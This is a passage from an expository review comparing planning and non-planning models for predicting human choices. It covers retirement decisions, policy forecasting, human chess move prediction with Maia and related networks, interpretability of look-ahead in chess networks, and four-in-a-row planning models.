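The models differed in how they described workers' tastes as well as in their decision rules. In the option value model, a worker's unrecorded taste for work carries over from one year to the next. In the dynamic programming models, each year brings a new random shock, and some versions add a fixed personal taste. Dynamic programming has to evaluate future shocks, so Lumsdaine and colleagues gave it this simpler structure to keep the calculation manageable. A better decision rule could therefore tie with a worse one if it was paired with a less accurate description of tastes.

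The fitted preferences depend on these assumptions. The estimate of β was about 0.90 in the option value model, 0.62 in one version of dynamic programming and 0.92 in the other. With β = 0.62, $100 next year counts for $62 today. Yet all three models gave similar forecasts for 1982, so a good forecast is weak evidence of how far ahead the workers were looking.

The models' forecasts differed more for a policy that nobody had tried. Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated removing the option of drawing Social Security, the American state pension, at 62, so that everyone had to wait until 65. The forecast departure rate at 62 fell from 26% to 22% in the option value model, from 27% to 18% in one version of dynamic programming, and from 24% to 21% in the other. Changing the assumption about random shocks affected the forecasts more than changing the decision rule, and leaving out the company pension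 affected them far more than either. When they fitted the second dynamic programming version to Social Security benefits alone, its forecast rate fell from 29% to 8%.

In a comment on Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1994), in *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement*, the economist John Rust gave a reason why the two rules agreed so closely. Waiting for news has value only when the news could change the decision, and workers in the models received very little news. The models assumed that workers knew their future wages exactly, and the random shocks were small.

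His two-year example shows how uncertain future wages must be before the two rules lead to different choices. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year, and a year of retirement is worth 120 to him. Retiring now gives 240 over the two years, and working one more year before retiring gives 220, so he retires under both rules. Now let next year's wage be uncertain, still averaging 100. The option value rule gives the same answer because it uses only the average. Under dynamic programming, the worker stays if the second year is worth more than 140 on average. If the wage is equally likely to be 50 or 150, he would retire at 50 and work at 150, so the second year is worth (120 + 150)/2 = 135 on average, and he should still retire now. If it is equally likely to be 20 or 180, the average is 150 and he should stay. With two equally likely wages, the rules disagree only if the wages are more than 60% above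 and below their average.

Few office workers near the end of a career face swings in pay that large. Rust expected the forecasts to differ more under pensions whose payout depends on investment returns, and among people who might return to work after retiring. He also argued that workers risk very large medical bills if they leave their jobs before 65, when Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, begins.

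That risk may explain a failure shared by both forward-looking models. In 1980, 85% of the 20 workers aged 65 left, but the models forecast 35% and 32%. In the 1994 study, Lumsdaine and colleagues added the average cost of medical cover to workers' incomes and still missed the peak in departures at 65. Rust reported that he and Christopher Phelan reproduced it with a dynamic programming model that included the whole range of possible medical bills, including rare catastrophic ones, instead of the average. This is evidence that modelling more planning improves prediction, at least for this decision. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed the peak to an "age-65 retirement effect" that money doesn't explain. If they are right, a forecaster could capture it with a single rule that most people still working at 65 leave.

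### Tests on other employers

The 1994 study repeated the comparison at a second company with a different pension plan. Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted the models to departures in 1982, then forecast departures under a special offer in January and February 1983, when departure rates rose to three to five times their usual level. For men, the option value model fitted the 1982 data better, with a chi-square of 28 compared with 64 for dynamic programming. Dynamic programming forecast the response to the offer better, with a chi-square of 50 compared with 74 for the option value model.

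They also applied the preferences estimated by dynamic programming at the first company to the second. These preferences fitted slightly less well than new estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant. This transfer is stronger evidence for the approach than a good fit at either company.

In *The Military Pension, Compensation, and Retirement of U.S. Air Force Pilots*, Ausink and Wise made the same comparison for the military, where officers qualify for a pension after 20 years. They added the Annualized Cost of Leaving model, a simpler calculation that the US Department of Defense used. They fitted all three models to pilots in two Air Force commands in 1988, then forecast departures in another command and in the following year, after the Air Force had introduced a new bonus for staying.

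On the 1988 data, the option value model had a chi-square of 29, compared with 52 for dynamic programming and 70 for the Pentagon's model. The two forward-looking models gave similar forecasts up to 20 years of service. After that, Ausink and Wise found that the option value model followed the jumps in departures much better, both in 1988 and in the new forecasts. The Pentagon's model predicted that the bonus would keep many more pilots than the other two models predicted. The Air Force did not get the reduction in departures it wanted.

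Army re-enlistment gave a different result. In *Estimating Dynamic Models of Quit Behavior*, Daula and Moffitt (1995) found that dynamic programming and simpler models fitted about equally well, but that dynamic programming gave more plausible predictions of how soldiers would respond to future pay changes. Judging predictions by their plausibility is a weaker test than comparing them with what soldiers later did.

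Belloni (2008), in *The Option Value Model in the Retirement Literature*, reviewed these comparisons and another on applications for disability insurance. He concluded that the option value model generally predicted as well as dynamic programming, with Daula and Moffitt as the exception. He also explained that a predictor needs to look further than next year if a pension penalises leaving for several years and then pays a large premium, because a one-year comparison forecasts that people leave before the premium. If the pension grows smoothly, comparing this year with next may be enough.

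The economists disagreed about whether the simpler rule is also more realistic. Lumsdaine and colleagues suggested that a complex model might require calculations that most people can't do. Rust replied that a 386, an ordinary desktop computer of the time, could solve either model quickly, and that people reason far better than such a machine.

Fitting an exact planner can still require solving a dynamic program thousands of times for each person in the data, and the computing time rises rapidly with each added variable, according to *A Model of Air Force Enlisted Retention* (2025). The report instead uses conditional choice probability estimation, a shortcut that replaces much of the planning with records of past choices.

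The shortcut is easiest to see in the version of dynamic programming shown in the table. There, the probability of leaving depends only on the gap between the value of staying and the value of leaving:

value of staying − value of leaving = σ × ln((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the share of people in a given position who leave, and σ measures the size of the random shocks. If 20% leave, staying is worth 1.39σ more than leaving, and the modeller can calculate this from the data without working backwards from the last decision. But the shares come from the old pay and pension rules, so the modeller generally still has to solve the planning problem to forecast choices under new rules.

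### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns fitted to behaviour under one policy may fail under another, because they reflect how people responded to the old policy. Rust traces the argument back to a 1953 paper by Marschak. Following this argument, researchers would estimate things that a policy change does not affect, such as people's preferences, and then work out how people would act under the new rules.

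Age helped the probit predict departures in 1980 partly because the pension rules gave workers of certain ages a reason to leave. The 1982 bonus altered workers' incentives without altering their ages, so the forecast hardly changed. The option value model instead uses estimates of k and β, so the economists could add the bonus to the income from leaving and recalculate.

The critique doesn't imply that a predictor has to plan. A well-known counterexample is Daniel McFadden's forecast of ridership on BART, the railway that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. Before it opened, he and his colleagues studied how commuters chose between driving, sharing a car and taking the bus. Their model gave each way of travelling a value based mainly on its cost and travel time, and applied the softmax rule. Nobody had used BART yet, so they forecast its ridership by entering its fares and journey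 times into the model. The model predicted that BART would carry about 6% of trips to work, which was close to its later share. The official forecast was about 15%.

This model contains valuation but no planning, since a commuter's choice on one morning has little effect on the next. It still passed the kind of test Lucas had in mind, because commuters' willingness to trade money for time did not depend on whether the railway existed. The result is one forecast for one city, so its success may have been luck.

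Planning matters more when parents decide whether to keep a child in school, because schooling today changes what the child can earn later. In the late 1990s, the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school, and it chose at random which villages would start first. In a 2006 paper, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a dynamic programming model of parents' decisions without using any data from after the payments began. They then used the model to forecast the effect of the payments, and the forecast broadly matched the results of the experiment.

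The model could forecast the effect of a subsidy that was absent from its data because child wages differed between families. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. Suppose that is 10 pesos a day. A subsidy of 4 pesos then reduces the cost of school to 6, and the model had already been fitted to families' responses to such differences. Todd and Wolpin's forecast therefore shows that a planning model can predict responses to a new policy. It is weaker evidence that the planning was necessary, because a one-step model that used the same child wages might also have forecast much of the rise in attendance.

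## Chess moves by players of different strength

Chess players think about their opponent's replies before they move, so their choices are a harder test for a predictor without planning than choices between gambles. In the retirement models, a computer could find the best date to retire by working backwards from age 70. Chess has too many possible sequences of moves for that. With about 20 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side allow about 160,000 sequences. A forecaster can use a program that searches some of these sequences, or can learn what players tend to do from records of games.

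The records come mostly from Lichess, a free website where people have played more than a billion games. Every player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500, and 10% of players are above 2000.

### How an engine chooses a move

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, builds a tree of moves and replies down to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at the end of the tree and works backwards, assuming that both sides pick their best move. Suppose a player can capture a pawn, but the opponent can then take a knight, worth about three pawns. A search that stops after the capture scores the move at +1. Including the reply lowers the score to −2, so a quiet move that loses nothing ranks higher.

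AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a neural network with a different kind of search, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of it. The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value estimates who will win. The engine then runs many simulations, each following one path down the tree. At every position on the path, it takes the move with the highest

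Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, and c sets how closely the search follows the policy. At the end of the path, the network evaluates the new position, and the engine updates Q for every move that led there. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and the engine normally plays the move it has visited most.

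Suppose the policy gives the pawn capture a probability of 0.8 and the quiet move 0.1. After nine simulations, the search has visited the capture six times and the quiet move three times, with average values of 0.1 and 0.4. If c is 2, the capture scores 0.79 and the quiet move 0.55, so the next simulation follows the capture again. If c is 0.5, the scores are 0.27 and 0.44, so it follows the quiet move. With a smaller c, it takes fewer simulations for the average values to outweigh the policy's probabilities.

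AlphaZero's neural network lets it search mainly a few promising lines. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero still won their 100-game match without losing a game, though some people later disputed the match conditions.

### Maia and the weakened engines

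Chess websites often give weaker players a beatable opponent by limiting how deeply Stockfish can search. This gives a simple model of a bounded chooser, who plans correctly but only a few moves ahead. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how well engines match the moves people choose, using Stockfish at 15 depth limits and eight versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training.

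Maia, a predictor of human chess moves, uses the design of Leela's network but learned from human games instead of games the engine played against itself. It consists of nine separate networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Maia runs no tree search and predicts the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

The test used 10,000 further games from each band, or about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out the first ten half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) because players often memorise openings. They also left out all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They scored each model by **move-matching accuracy**, the share of positions in which its top move was the one the person played.

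| Model | Best accuracy | Rating band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, partly trained | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

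Across all bands, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of players' moves. Maia's lowest score was 46%, when the network trained on the 1900 band predicted players in the 1100 band. This equalled the best score of any engine. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near its own band, usually one band higher, and less accurate for players further away in either direction.

Stockfish matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak players at every depth. At depth 15, it was 5 percentage points more accurate for the 1900 rating band than for the 1100 band. Limiting its depth did not make its moves more like those of weak players, and one of its strongest versions predicted their moves best. People's mistakes are therefore not simply those of a good planner who stops early. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did.

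However, comparing human moves with Stockfish's is a limited test of planning as a model of people. Stockfish's developers designed it to win, and nobody adjusted its evaluation to match human choices. Researchers have made that adjustment in planning models of four-in-a-row, a simpler game.

An accuracy of 53% may also be closer to the highest possible accuracy than it seems. If 50% of players at some level choose one move in a position, 30% another and 20% a third, even a model that predicts these shares exactly can match at most 50% of their moves.

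McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then tried adding tree search to Maia. Ten simulations per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no difference. Search probably lowers accuracy because it rules out tempting bad moves whose flaws the human player missed. Adding the previous 12 half-moves to the network's input raised accuracy by about 3 points. Most of this history is irrelevant to finding a good move, but it may give clues to a person's plan.

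### Search that stays close to the human network

The accuracy lost by adding search depends on how far the search can depart from the network's policy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran 50 simulations per move on three of the Maia networks in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, varying c, the constant that controls this departure. The table gives the percentage of moves that each network matched among players in its own rating band.

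| Setting | 1100 band | 1500 band | 1900 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| c = 5 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| c = 2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 |

Search that stayed close to the policy improved every network. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900. Stronger players were also best fitted by a lower value of c, which gives the search more influence. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and react to smaller differences in value, so modelling their planning is more useful.

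This corrects the 2020 result but doesn't fully explain it. The lowest value of c caused a drop of 3.7 points at 1100 and only 0.8 at 1900, less than the 5 to 10 points that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found. Other details of the two searches may also have differed.

Search had a larger effect on how well the networks played. Maia's 1900 network plays well below the level of the people it learned from. With some settings of c, the network with search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, and it also predicted human moves better.

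### One network for all ratings

Nine separate networks can give inconsistent forecasts. One may predict that players in its rating band find the right move, while the next predicts that slightly better players miss it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its average accuracy in predicting players' moves was 53.25%, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network and about 40% for the best version of Stockfish they tested. Maia-2 runs no search, and its input includes the current position but no earlier moves.

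### Search that follows human thinking time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that represents a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model represents text as a sequence of words. Its network has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie predicts the next move, the likely winner and how many seconds a person would spend on the move. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times.

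Allie uses the thinking time it predicts to decide how much to search. It runs more simulations when it predicts a long think and few or none when it predicts an instant reply, with an average of 50 per move.

Search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting players' moves only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the gain appeared among players rated 2300 and above. Running the same number of simulations on every move also gave 55.9%, so adjusting the amount of search to thinking time did not improve overall accuracy.

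To test Allie's strength, Zhang and colleagues had four versions of it and the original Maia networks play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The three versions of Allie in the table below were meant to match their opponents' ratings. The researchers grouped the opponents by rating and measured how far each version's performance was from each group's average.

| Version of Allie | Average gap in rating points | Performance against players rated 2500 |
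|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 2136 |
| Same amount of search on every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Search based on thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

Search did much more to help Allie play at the right strength than to help it predict moves. One reason is that a single blunder can lose a game but hardly affects accuracy averaged over many moves. If 2% of a network's moves are blunders that its opponent would never make, the chance of at least one such blunder in 40 moves is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Another reason is that accuracy counts only the network's most likely move, while the version without search picks moves at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes plays unlikely blunders.

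### Maia-3 and the strongest players

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3, a network that outperformed Allie without using search. It represents each of the board's 64 squares with its own set of numbers and adjusts the links between squares to the position, for instance to reflect how the pieces move. Monroe and colleagues tested it on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used for Allie.

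| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 92 | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 | No | 55.7% |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 355 | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 | No | 57.1% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on slower games than the blitz games in the test. Maia-2 also receives only the current position, whereas Maia-3 receives the previous seven as well, which substantially improved its predictions. A better network added more accuracy than search had added to Allie, but Monroe and colleagues did not test whether search would also improve Maia-3.

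*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses Stockfish's evaluations to improve Maia-3's predictions of very strong players' moves. It takes the 16 moves Maia-3 rates most likely, scores each with Stockfish, and gives the scores to a small network that adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. Among blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and reduced negative log-likelihood by 18.5%.

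To check that the search was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores lowered the negative log-likelihood by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% above 3000. The version without them was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3. The scores helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it.

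These results could partly reflect cheating, because a player who secretly uses an engine is easy to predict with an engine. Known bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied more than three quarters of the moves by players rated above 3000. Carlson removed them, but he can't have caught every cheat. Still, cheating is unlikely to be the full explanation, given similar tests in the board game Go. Search improved forecasts by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go engines were available. It made no measurable difference for strong amateurs.

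Carlson connects this to older research on expertise. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate only slightly more than weaker players, and Chase and Simon traced the masters' advantage to seeing which moves are worth considering. In Matilda, the network supplies candidate moves and the search checks them. The search improves forecasts only for players who are very good at checking moves.

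Matilda does not show whether search would help for ordinary players. Carlson ran no engine searches for players rated below 2500, or for blitz games between 2500 and 2800, so the small gains in those games came from other parts of the model. The evidence for players below 2300 is that Jacob and colleagues improved on the original Maia networks by 0.2 to 1.1 points, while Allie showed no visible improvement. Nearly all the data also come from fast games. Jacob and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy improves further when players have more time, so search might matter more in slow tournament games.

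### Strong play without a search

Search might add little to a good network because the network already does some of the planning internally. Networks can play strong chess without a search tree. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a network with 270 million parameters that estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, which is a one-step comparison as described in the first section.

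*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes its network as playing at grandmaster strength, with a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. But the network was rated 2299 in a tournament against other engines. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings depend so much on the opponents.

The network learned its values from a chess engine that uses search, so the planning took place before the game. Leela's network also learns from search, because its training adjusts the policy to match how often the search visited each move. A forecaster who uses either network runs no search but still benefits from the search done for training.

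### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network could learn these results as patterns on the current board, or it could learn to work out future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence of learned look-ahead in Leela's network, which they ran without its tree search. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

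In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it stores for h4 should affect its first move, although nothing moves to h4 until later. The researchers tested this with activation patching, in which they replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell.

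- Replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move had a large effect, enough on average to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, apart from the altered one and the square of the first move, had less than a third of that effect on the log-odds.
- One part of the network often passed information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Removing this single link, out of about 1.5 million, greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
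- A simple classifier could read White's best second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the chess network studied can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies strongly between positions.

This is good evidence that a network without search can plan. It comes from difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

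### Does Maia plan internally?

The findings on Leela don't show whether Maia learned to plan, because the two networks were trained on different moves. Leela's training rewards finding the move that a search prefers, so looking ahead is useful whenever it finds a better move. Maia's training rewards matching the move a person played, so looking ahead should help when the person also looked ahead, but could make the prediction worse when the person overlooked the opponent's reply.

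Even if Maia had learned to look ahead, its forecasts might not depend on that ability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on other puzzles and argues that Leela's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher settings. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting. So when Maia-2 predicts that a beginner will leave a piece undefended, its internal numbers usually still encode the threat to that piece.

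Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into moves. In new positions of the same kind, at rating settings below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. Retraining with only the highest rating setting gave nearly the same result, 80.0%. The rating therefore seems to affect how the network uses information about the position more than what information it contains. These figures don't measure general playing strength, because the researchers selected positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting and trained a separate last layer for each concept.

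All 172 concepts describe the current board, so the study does not provide evidence of planning. It does show that a model predicting weak players' moves can contain much of the knowledge needed to play better than they do. The model does not rely on a weak player's knowledge of chess to predict their mistakes.

Litman (2026) switched off parts of Maia-3 one at a time at ratings from 700 to 2500 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Maia-3's predictions depended more on its later layers at higher ratings, especially for tactics such as knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Later layers can use the results of more earlier processing, but the number of layers is not how many moves ahead the network looks.

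Like Leela's network, Maia-3 stores separate numbers for each square, so researchers could apply Jenner's tests to it directly. To find out whether its forecasts need look-ahead, they would also have to remove the look-ahead and measure any loss of accuracy. D'Eon and colleagues did this for matrix games by building a network that could not reason about the opponent's reply.

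## Four-in-a-row, where planning models were fitted to people

Stockfish predicted people's chess moves poorly, but nobody had adjusted it to match them. A fairer test of planning fits a model that searches ahead to each player, then checks whether its forecasts get worse without the search. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) ran this test with the board game four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*.

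Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far more than the usual laboratory tasks, such as the two-step task, but it is still simple enough for researchers to fit a planning model to one person's moves.

### Valuing a board and searching ahead

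The model starts with a rough value for a board, worked out without looking ahead. It counts four patterns for each player: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a line and four in a line. An unfinished pattern counts only if the line still has room for four. A fifth feature rewards pieces near the centre. For black, the value is

V = w_centre × (centre score) + c_black × Σ wᵢ nᵢ(black) − c_white × Σ wᵢ nᵢ(white) + noise

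Here nᵢ is the number of patterns of type i and wᵢ is the weight of that type. The multiplier c equals a constant C for the player about to move and 1 for the other player. They differ because the player about to move can win at once with three in a line, while the other player's opponent may block it first.

To choose a move, the model then works through these steps:

1. With a small probability, it plays a random move and stops.
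2. It drops some patterns at random and ignores them for the whole move. This stands for a person overlooking part of the board.
3. It values the position after every legal move and prunes any move whose value is more than a threshold θ below the best.
4. It follows the line in which both sides make their best moves so far, and adds the possible next moves at the end of that line. It prunes these too, then passes the new values back, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself.
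5. After each round it stops with probability γ. Otherwise it repeats step 4.
6. It plays the move with the highest value.

The model has ten parameters: five weights, C, θ, γ, and the rates of dropped patterns and random moves. If γ is 0.01, the search lasts 100 rounds on average.

### One move

Suppose black has three pairs, white has one, and it is black's turn. With invented settings, a pair is worth 1, three in a line is worth 4, and C is 2. The example ignores the centre and the noise.

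Move A turns one of black's pairs into a three. White is next to move, so white's pair counts double, and the position is worth 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. Move B blocks white's pair and leaves black with three pairs, worth 3. A model that looks no further ahead plays A.

In the next round, the model considers white's replies to A. One reply blocks black's three and also turns white's pair into a three. Black is now about to move, so the two remaining black pairs count double, and the value is 4 − 4 = 0. A's value falls from 4 to 0, so B now has the highest value, 3. If the model finds no strong reply to B in the next round, it plays B.

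The model can still make the mistake in several ways. If it has dropped white's three in that part of the board, it rates the reply as harmless, A's value stays at 4, and the model plays A. If θ is 0.5, the model prunes B in the first round and never considers it again.

### Fitting the model to players

Forty people played against each other in pairs for 50 minutes and made about 137 moves each. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the model's ten parameters separately for each person and tested the model on moves they had held back. It predicted 40.8% of them, whereas guessing among 25 empty squares would be right 4% of the time.

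A predictor that includes a search takes a lot of computation to fit. There is no formula for the probability of a move, because the dropped patterns, the noise and the length of the search are all random. The researchers had to simulate the model many times and compare its moves with the person's. Fitting each version of the model to one person's data took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

They compared the model with 22 alternatives. Some lacked one component, and others used a different kind of search or extra features. The version without search stops after step 3 and plays the move with the highest immediate value, so it still compares options but doesn't plan. Both this version and one that never overlooks a pattern predicted held-out moves worse than the full model.

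The two omissions worsen predictions in different positions. Search matters most when a player has several reasonable moves and needs to look far ahead to tell them apart. In one position, the no-search model prefers a losing move and the full model prefers one that draws, but seeing this requires following a forced sequence of ten moves. Dropped patterns account for players who miss an immediate win or fail to block one.

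An "oracle" that always makes an objectively correct move, choosing at random among equally good ones, also predicted people less well than the fitted model. The best predictor here plans, but only as far and as carefully as people do.

### Response times and eye movements

A search model could fit moves well for the wrong reason, such as its extra flexibility making up for a poor list of patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore used parameters estimated from people's moves in games to predict other things about those people.

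| What the model had to predict | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two given moves a person prefers, in positions chosen to be hard | 58.6% correct (chance is 50%) |
| How a person rates their winning chances on a seven-point scale | Average correlation 0.38 |
| How long a person takes over each move | Average correlation 0.35 |
| Which empty squares a person looks at | Average correlation 0.54 |

To predict response times, they added a rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision, and used the resulting tree as the predictor. The rule's cut-off can't be estimated from moves, so predicting response times required something beyond the fitted model.

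The eye-tracking data came from only ten people, and the correlation alone doesn't prove that they planned, because someone who evaluates moves only one step ahead also looks at promising squares. The stronger evidence is that squares from later in the model's planned line, up to seven moves deep, also helped predict where people looked, though less than squares from the next move or two. In examples where people missed a winning or blocking square, most had never looked at it, which supports the idea that people overlook patterns.

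### Do stronger players plan deeper?

Chess researchers have long disagreed about the roles of pattern recognition and look-ahead, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, still call this an important debate.

Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play for five sessions and refitted the model after each one. Planning depth, defined as the average length of the model's best line, grew by about a quarter of a move per session. People also overlooked fewer patterns, but the weights they gave to patterns did not get more accurate. Players gained about 90 rating points in total, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention.

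- **Thinking time.** Players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they were not planning deeper just by taking longer.
- **Time limits.** Thirty other people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as the researchers had predicted, by roughly 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits. However, people did not play better with more time. The model attributes this to a higher rate of overlooked patterns at the longest limit, which is a less natural result.
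- **A phone app.** Among 1,000 users of a version made by the company Peak, depth rose by about 0.9 moves over their first 100 games.

The increase in planning depth with experience is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves. The fitted depth of 4 to 6 moves is higher than players reported or earlier studies found. The model adds noise at every step, so it plans the later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. The early-stopping rule lowers the estimates, but they still rise with experience. Stronger players also had higher depth estimates in every alternative version of the model where depth could be measured.

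Better pattern recognition may make deeper search possible. In a memory test, experienced players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses. If they take in a position faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time.

### A network trained on ten million games

The fitted model outperformed the alternatives, but the same researchers had devised those alternatives. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) estimated how much better any predictor could do, using 10,874,547 games from the phone app. In these games, 1.2 million users made about 83 million moves, always playing first against a computer.

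The researchers trained 25 neural networks of increasing size to predict a user's move from the current board. The networks do not search ahead. They stopped at the size where a larger network no longer helped, and treated that network's score as an approximate noise ceiling. They then fitted a single set of parameters for the planning model to the same training games.

| Predictor | Accuracy on held-out moves | Negative log-likelihood per move |
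|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 34.88% | 2.17 |
| Largest network | 41.71% | 1.87 |

The difference in log-likelihood means the network typically gave a person's move about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model gave it. The network also reproduced people's average habits almost exactly, such as how far from the centre they play as the game goes on.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers fitted the planning model. In the laboratory, each player had their own parameters, whereas here 1.2 million people shared one set. A network can learn that the population contains different kinds of player and spread its probabilities accordingly. The ceiling also applies only to predictors that see nothing but the board. *Otter* (2026) raised accuracy in chess by 5.24 points by adding the last 20 moves to the input.

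### What the planning model had missed

Comparing the planning model directly with people's moves was not much help. Its forecast differed from the player's move in about 2.7 million test positions, and many of those moves were slips that no model could forecast. Most positions after the opening had occurred only once. Kuperwajs and colleagues instead sorted positions by how much the model's forecasts differed from the network's, inspected the largest differences by hand, and made three cumulative changes to the model.

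The first was a preference for corners on the opening move, especially the top left. It has no strategic purpose, and adding it improved the forecasts only slightly.

The second concerned defence, where the model often ignored an immediate threat and attacked elsewhere, which people and the network did not systematically do. This happened because the model scored attacking moves so highly that it pruned the blocking move before exploring it. Adding a weight for immediate threats fixed this and produced the largest improvement.

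The third change gave value to lines of three at the edge of the board that can never become four, because users seemed to build and block them. This version did not improve on the second, so there is no good evidence that people value such lines.

The first two changes reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.031, about a tenth of the gap to the network. The changes altered how the model evaluates positions and, through the pruning, which moves it considers, but none made it search deeper. Some of the remaining errors also seem to reflect people's habits. When a game starts away from the centre, people keep playing near the existing pieces, but the model returns to the centre.

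Kuperwajs and colleagues did not test whether the network had learned to look ahead internally, as Leela's chess network did.

### Forecasting moves and explaining players

The network is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict the next move and has millions of games. A network that size would memorise 137 moves from one person, but the planning model's ten parameters can be estimated from a single session.

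Unlike a move-predicting network, the planning model also has parameters that can be turned into estimates of how far someone looks ahead and how often they overlook a pattern, and its search tree gives a forecast of thinking time. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used four-in-a-row to study people with damage to the front of the brain. For that purpose, knowing which part of a person's planning has changed is more useful than a few extra points of accuracy in predicting their moves. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that tree search has become the main framework for modelling human planning.

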